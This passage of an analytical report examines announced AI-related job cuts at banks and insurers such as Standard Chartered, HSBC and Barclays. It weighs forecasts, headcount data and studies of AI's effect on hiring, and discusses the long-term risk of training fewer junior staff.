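| Standard Chartered, May 2026 | Over 15% of corporate functions, about 7,800 jobs | To 2030 | Support staff, such as personnel | Redundancies, according to Reuters | Automation and AI |
| HSBC, reported in 2026 | About 20,000 (10%) | Three to five years | Middle and back office | – | AI |
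| ABN Amro, November 2025 | About 20% of full-time staff | To 2028 | – | – | Mainly automation |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2025 | No number | – | – | Limited cuts, slower hiring | AI programme |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2025 | About 10% of consumer operations staff | Five years | Operations | – | AI |
| Citigroup, January 2024 | 20,000 | To end of 2026 | – | – | Reorganisation |
| Allianz Partners, reported in November 2025 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 12 to 18 months | Call centres | – | AI |
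| Chubb, December 2025 | Up to 20% | Three to four years | – | – | Automation and AI |

AJ Bell's *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage* reports that Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15 per cent of its corporate function roles by 2030. The bank did not give a number of jobs, and published figures range from 7,000 jobs to 12 per cent of the workforce. Li, writing for Reuters, put the staff in those roles at more than 52,000, and 15 per cent of that is 7,800. Reuters rounded this down to "more than 7,000", while City AM's *Standard Chartered bets on AI as it cuts ‘lower value human capital’* rounded it up to "almost 8,000". The bank has nearly 82,000 staff, so a cut of 7,800 would be about 9.5 per cent of the workforce, not 12.

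Cutting 7,800 jobs by the end of 2030 works out to about 1,700 a year, which is slower than the bank's recent pace. Bill Winters, its chief executive, has said that it automated away some 25,000 jobs in 11 years, or about 2,300 a year. The bank replaced those jobs with others, and its total headcount stayed level. Nobody outside the bank can yet tell whether it will do so again.

The figure of 20,000 job cuts at HSBC is the least certain of the large ones. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* describes the bank as committed to the cuts, but Outlook Business says only that HSBC is reportedly examining reductions, so it is safer to treat the number as a leak than as a plan. According to Cameron, Bloomberg also reported that HSBC would cut about half of the management and specialist posts in its British wealth division, on top of the 70 per cent cut in advisers there.

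Barclays has given the most detail. Its programme should save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, according to *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026). That is over £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, far more than a typical support worker costs, so much of the saving presumably comes from buildings, suppliers and old software.

Evidence for insurers is thinner. Reuters attributed the Allianz Partners figure to a person familiar with the plan. Chubb, one of the largest American property insurers, gave its own figure to investors. Chubb's 20 per cent is twice the share Standard Chartered plans to cut, and over a shorter period.

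### Forecasts that follow the announcements

In January 2025 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, reported that technology chiefs at large banks expected to cut a net 3 per cent of staff on average over the next three to five years. A year later Morgan Stanley's analysts predicted that European banks would cut 10 per cent of jobs by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *AI is forecast to 'put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk'* (2026). They looked at 35 lenders with about 2.12 million staff, according to FStech's *Morgan Stanley says 200,000 European banking jobs 'under threat' from AI*, so the cuts would come to roughly 212,000 jobs. By May 2026 they had doubled the forecast to as much as 20 per cent, or about 400,000 jobs.

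The three numbers forecast different things. Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed managers around the world, while Morgan Stanley covered Europe and included branch closures, which would have continued without AI. The Next Web attributes the rise from 10 to 20 per cent in five months to the number of banks that had publicly committed to restructuring in that time, and to executives' comments about productivity on earnings calls. The forecast is therefore partly based on the announcements and is not independent evidence for them.

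Morgan Stanley expects banks to make most of the cuts through attrition, early retirement and negotiated exits. Cuts through attrition reduce recruitment, because the bank doesn't replace everyone who leaves. Suppose that 7 per cent of a bank's staff leave each year (an invented but ordinary rate). A bank of 10,000 people then hires 700 a year to stay level. To shrink by 10 per cent over five years, it has to hire about 30 per cent fewer people, and to shrink by 20 per cent, more than 60 per cent fewer.

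### Staff numbers so far

Employment at large banks has hardly changed since 2011. TAB Insights, a banking research firm, counted 4.33 million staff at 25 of the world's largest banks in 2011, 4.22 million in 2021, 4.36 million in 2024 and 4.35 million in 2025. The fall in 2025 was the first since 2021, but at about 10,000 people, or 0.2 per cent, it was hardly larger than the rounding in these figures.

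The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.7 million people in US finance and insurance at the end of 2025, a total that covers banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers. Barclays' entire programme would change that total by less than 0.1 per cent, even if all of it fell in the United States. The plans in the table can't yet be seen in national totals, though a 20 per cent cut would be.

TAB Insights concludes that banks have used technology to do more with the same people, but individual banks' histories differ widely. DBS, the largest bank in Singapore, more than doubled its staff from 17,652 in 2011 to 41,354 in 2024, then cut back to 39,721 in 2025. HSBC's staff fell by 28 per cent between 2011 and 2025, from 288,316 to 208,720, while its revenue per employee rose by 33 per cent. Together, these changes imply that HSBC's total revenue was about 4 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2011, before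 adjusting for inflation.

The 20,000 job cuts reported at HSBC would roughly match the bank's past pace. Spread over three to five years, they would come to between 4,000 and 6,700 a year, and HSBC lost about 5,700 posts a year between 2011 and 2025, mostly before generative AI existed. If the reports are right, AI would let HSBC keep cutting at that pace even though 14 years of cuts have presumably used up the easier savings.

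TAB Insights also calculated that the world's largest banks would shed between 400,000 and 520,000 jobs by 2030 if they all copied Standard Chartered and HSBC. The upper figure comes from applying the mistaken 12 per cent for Standard Chartered to 4.35 million people. With the correct share, the cuts at either bank imply a loss of a little over 400,000.

A sample of today's largest banks also tends to contain banks that grew, sometimes by buying rivals. If a large bank takes over a smaller one outside the sample and cuts a third of the combined staff in overlapping jobs, its headcount can still rise. Check-processing volume at Cabot Bank similarly grew with each acquisition.

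Front-office jobs have grown at some of the banks that are automating most. JPMorgan Chase, which expects to employ fewer people in operations, increased its wealth advisers from about 7,000 in 2020 to 10,000 in 2025. That growth fits the claim that AI redesigns jobs well, though most of it came before the bank gave its staff generative AI.

### Is AI an excuse?

The union Unite, which represents many British bank staff, accuses Barclays of using AI as an "excuse" to get rid of loyal workers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), a blog's summary of the *Guardian*'s report, the bank's chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, was asked how many of the cuts were due to AI. He credited "the bulk" of the efficiency gains so far to investment in technology and simpler processes, and called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake".

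Barclays' history supports him. The bank also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 (Fortune, 2024), before it could have replaced many people with generative AI. A spokesperson said at the time that the bank was removing management layers and improving its technology and automation, according to Finextra. Apart from AI, the bank gave much the same reasons in its 2026 announcement.

The date may also reflect a change in employment law. Britain will remove the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, now about £124,000, from January 2027, so a highly paid banker could claim far more. Butcher reports in *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* that lawyers have told Reuters of a "sharp increase" in finance job cuts before Christmas. Barclays' remaining 4,000 cuts fall in the same weeks. Some employers are also moving jobs to countries where dismissal is easier, and AI does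 not account for those moves.

Some job cuts plainly have a cause other than AI. EMARKETER's *Will AI cost Europe's banking sector 200,000 jobs?* reports that UBS has cut more than 15,000 jobs since it took over its Swiss rival Credit Suisse in 2023. The two banks had the same head-office departments, so the merger would have led to those cuts even without AI.

But calling AI an excuse for the Barclays cuts goes too far. Anna Cross, the finance director, said that about 60 per cent of the restructuring actions concerned support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Software developers were not an obvious target for cuts in 2023, and the coding trials at ANZ and Ant Group make her reason believable. Cross also said that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10 per cent in a year.

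A bank may also cut jobs to pay for AI before AI has replaced anyone. Barclays' stated aim was to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment", according to The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). Standard Chartered announced its cuts with a target of raising return on tangible equity, a measure of profit, from 11.9 per cent in 2025 to about 18 per cent in 2030. Winters said the bank was not cutting costs but replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, and later apologised for the upset the phrase caused.

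His apology shows that executives have reasons to play AI down as well as up. Investors may like to hear about it, but staff and politicians do not. *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) reports that on the day of the Standard Chartered announcement, the head of another large bank told journalists over lunch that AI was having no material effect on jobs in the industry. Executives' statements that AI is or isn't affecting jobs are not good evidence by themselves.

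Counts based on employers' stated reasons have the same weakness. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that coaches people who lose their jobs, found that employers cited AI for 120,136 of the 573,195 job cuts they announced between January and September 2026, or 21 per cent, more than for any other reason. In September alone the share was 9 per cent. The figures cover planned cuts, some spread over several years, and the firm takes each employer's reason as given.

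Surveys suggest that companies expect AI to reduce their workforce sooner than it does. In 2025, 32 per cent of the companies that the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed expected a reduction within a year, and a year later 14 per cent reported one. In 2026, 39 per cent expected a reduction in the coming year. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stays the same, about 17 per cent will make one. The figures cover all industries, and the cuts that managers expected may still come later.

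Barclays seems to have exaggerated AI's role less than the headlines did. If Venkatakrishnan meant more than half by "bulk", AI accounts for fewer than 2,500 of the 5,000 jobs, or under 3 per cent of the bank's 93,000 staff.

### Two studies of financial firms' accounts

Yu and Li (2026), in *From Clerks to Agentic AI*, conclude that automation in finance has so far transformed work more than it has replaced workers. Part of their evidence shows revenue per employee rising through successive waves of technology since the 1980s. For the AI era, they counted terms such as "machine learning" and "workflow automation" in the annual filings of Bank of America, BNY, JPMorgan, State Street and S&P Global, which sells financial data. They then compared the counts with the companies' results.

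When a company wrote more about AI, it managed more assets per employee but earned less revenue per employee. Its labour cost per employee did not change measurably, which Yu and Li read as a sign that firms are not quickly cutting staff.

Labour cost per employee cannot show whether a firm has cut jobs. Suppose a bank employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year and 100 officers at $100,000, an average of $75,000. If it dismisses half of the clerks, it cuts a quarter of these jobs, but the average cost rises to about $83,000. A bank could therefore automate much of its back office and appear, on this measure, to have raised pay. Yu and Li acknowledge that their study of five firms is a pilot and that its results are associations. Their conclusion may be right, but headcount would have been the natural measure.

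*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) covers 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025, but it measures profit, not jobs. It finds that banks that adopted generative AI were more profitable than others, but that adoption itself reduced their return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) by 4.28 percentage points. The reduction was larger at small banks than at large ones.

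Only 126 of the 809 institutions had complete data, and the estimate of adoption's causal effect is based on 10 adopters and 36 other banks. Splitting these by size leaves 4 large adopters and 6 small ones. A bank counted as an adopter if its filings contained a term from a list that included "digital transformation" and "algorithmic trading" as well as "ChatGPT", so a bank could qualify without using AI, for example by describing a website update as digital transformation.

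The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average return on equity in the data was 10.8 per cent, so mentioning AI would have cut a bank's profit by about 40 per cent. Kikuchi dates adoption from early 2023, when several American regional banks failed and higher interest rates hurt many others, and ten banks are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of that turmoil. The quarter-by-quarter results add further doubt, because the adopters' profits were falling before they adopted AI and improved in the quarter when they did.

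The other half of the study examines how one bank's adoption affects the profits of similar banks. It lists 24,270 observations (exactly 809 banks times 30 quarters), but profit figures existed for only 13,777 of them. Kikuchi's idea that installing AI costs money before it saves any is plausible and would help to explain why banks cut jobs to pay for investment, but this study is weak evidence for it.

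### What payroll and hiring records show

Research on workers in all industries has much better data. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs with different exposure to AI. In the first version, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. In an update three months later, the relative fall was 16 per cent.

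The researchers compared occupations within the same firm, so a company's general troubles could not produce the result. The pattern also survived when they left out technology companies, which had hired too many people during the pandemic. A fall in demand for particular junior skills, for reasons unrelated to AI, could still produce it, as could firms moving junior office work abroad. The estimate is also relative to young people's employment in little-exposed jobs. If that grew by 5 per cent, a relative fall of 13 per cent would mean about 9 per cent fewer young people in exposed jobs.

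In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger used online CVs and job advertisements covering about 62 million American workers and 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mostly because adopters hired fewer beginners, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways besides their use of AI, and firms that buy their AI from a supplier, as most insurers and small banks probably do, would count as non-adopters.

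In Denmark, by contrast, a study found no change in pay or hours among workers who used chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including financial advisers, and linked their answers to official data on earnings and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent.

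The Danish and American findings are less contradictory than they look. An employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the earnings or hours of existing staff, and averages across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest. The Danish results also reflect older technology. They describe people typing questions into a 2023 or 2024 chatbot, which saved them 3 per cent of their week. That is too little to give a firm a reason to reduce its staff.

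The newest study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), uses share prices to estimate how much AI agents stand to affect individual companies. It draws on data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of AI models. OpenRouter records how much text the models process and how much of it involves using software tools, as agents do. For each of 1,784 listed American companies, the researchers measured whether its shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They then followed the companies' 34.8 million job advertisements.

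The main event studied was the release in September 2025 of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Before the release, companies whose shares moved with agent use advertised jobs at the same rate as others, but they advertised fewer in every month from October 2025. A company one standard deviation above average on this measure (roughly, more exposed than five in six companies) had 4.73 per cent lower growth in advertisements over six months. The figure was 4.54 per cent for junior and mid-level jobs, and there was no clear effect for senior jobs. Advertised pay did not fall.

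The fall appeared only for jobs that did not ask for AI skills. Advertisements that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed.

Stock prices are an unusual measure of exposure, but managers can't choose how their shares move in a given week as they can choose what to say about AI. The companies in question are also those that investors expect to gain from agents, so they are unlikely to be failing firms using AI as an excuse. However, weekly agent use is very volatile, OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and share prices can reflect prospects that affect hiring in other ways. The study compares companies with one another, so it cannot show whether total hiring fell. Its five broad industry groups do not separate banks and insurers from the rest.

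The effect is also small so far. A firm of 10,000 people that hires 1,000 a year would hire about 47 fewer, whereas European banks would have to reduce hiring by more than 60 per cent to meet Morgan Stanley's forecast through attrition alone, at the leaving rate assumed above. But agents are new, and the study's nine months had ended by September 2026, when agent use through OpenRouter was about 200 times higher than a year earlier.

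*The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reports analyses in which the companies that use AI most are also recruiting more people. Borri and colleagues compared firms within the same industry, adjusted for their characteristics, and found that broad use of AI made no clear difference to hiring once they had allowed for agents. Both findings can hold, because growing companies have money to spend on AI and also need staff, so a simple comparison will show the two together.

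### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

Slower hiring of entry-level workers is the most consistent finding in this evidence, and it would be expected in finance. TAB Insights reports slower recruitment of junior analysts and of staff in operations, credit processing and administration, and Crosman found banks freezing hiring in some areas. Neither gives figures for the decline in hiring.

Besides its effect on hiring, automation may remove the work through which junior staff learn. A junior credit analyst learns to recognize a failing company by typing company accounts into spreadsheets for three years, and software can now do that typing. TAB Insights considers this loss of training, Sisodia's "apprenticeship paradox", the most underestimated long-term risk to banks.

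A cut in trainee hiring would take years to reduce the number of experienced staff. In an invented example, a bank has 100 experienced loan officers, and seven leave each year. Training takes five years and one trainee in three completes it, so the bank has to hire 21 trainees a year to replace those who leave. If it cuts the intake to 10, the number of experienced officers stays the same for five years, because the trainees it already has continue to qualify. After that, only about three new officers a year replace the seven lost.

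| Years after the cut | Experienced officers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 84 |
| 15 | 73 |
| Eventually | 48 |

The managers who made the cut will probably have moved on before anyone notices a shortage. Each bank can also hope to hire officers its rivals have trained, which works as long as those rivals keep training them.

Whether 73 officers is a shortage depends on how many the bank still needs. If AI lets 60 officers do the work of 100, the bank needs only about 13 trainees a year, and hiring 10 a year would not leave it short for 25 years. People who expect AI to keep improving will therefore worry less about a shortage and more about job losses. The paradox is a serious problem only if banks need nearly as many experienced people as before. The redesign claim predicts this, so its supporters have the most reason to want banks to hire beginners.

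AI may also make training faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that new support agents at the software company they studied improved faster with an AI assistant, and fewer of them quit. If half of the bank's trainees stayed rather than a third, it would need 14 trainees a year instead of 21. Beginners gained the most from AI in several of the trials, so a firm could reasonably hire more of them, at lower pay, to do work that used to require experience. The hiring records suggest that firms have mostly not done this.

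One possible reason is that people can perform well with an AI assistant without learning, as the Argentine experiment suggested. A support agent can learn refund policies from good suggestions, but it is less clear that a credit analyst learns scepticism that way. No trial has followed trainees in lending or underwriting for long enough to find out.

Juniors may not be the only group at risk. HSBC's reported plans for its British wealth division would remove specialists, managers and most of the advisers, and Barclays is cutting developers. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, said of the Barclays cuts that people should ask which activities AI can do instead of assuming that seniority protects anyone. TAB Insights expects AI agents to take on work done by associates and vice-presidents, the bankers who turn juniors' analysis into a finished deal. Borri and colleagues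 found no clear effect on senior jobs in the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, so this risk is still a prediction.

Kiernan found that few tellers move up to jobs such as loan officer. Cutting a graduate job in credit analysis probably does more damage to a bank's supply of future experts than cutting a teller's job, though teller cuts do more harm to people without degrees.

TAB Insights recommends that banks hire fewer beginners, train them more deliberately with AI, and open careers in fields such as model checking and data management. This training costs more than on-the-job learning did, because juniors' work used to cover their pay while they learned. Barclays has promised £150 million for its employees' future skills by 2030. Over four years, that is £37.5 million a year, or about £400 for each of its 93,000 staff, compared with a saving of £1.1 billion in 2027.
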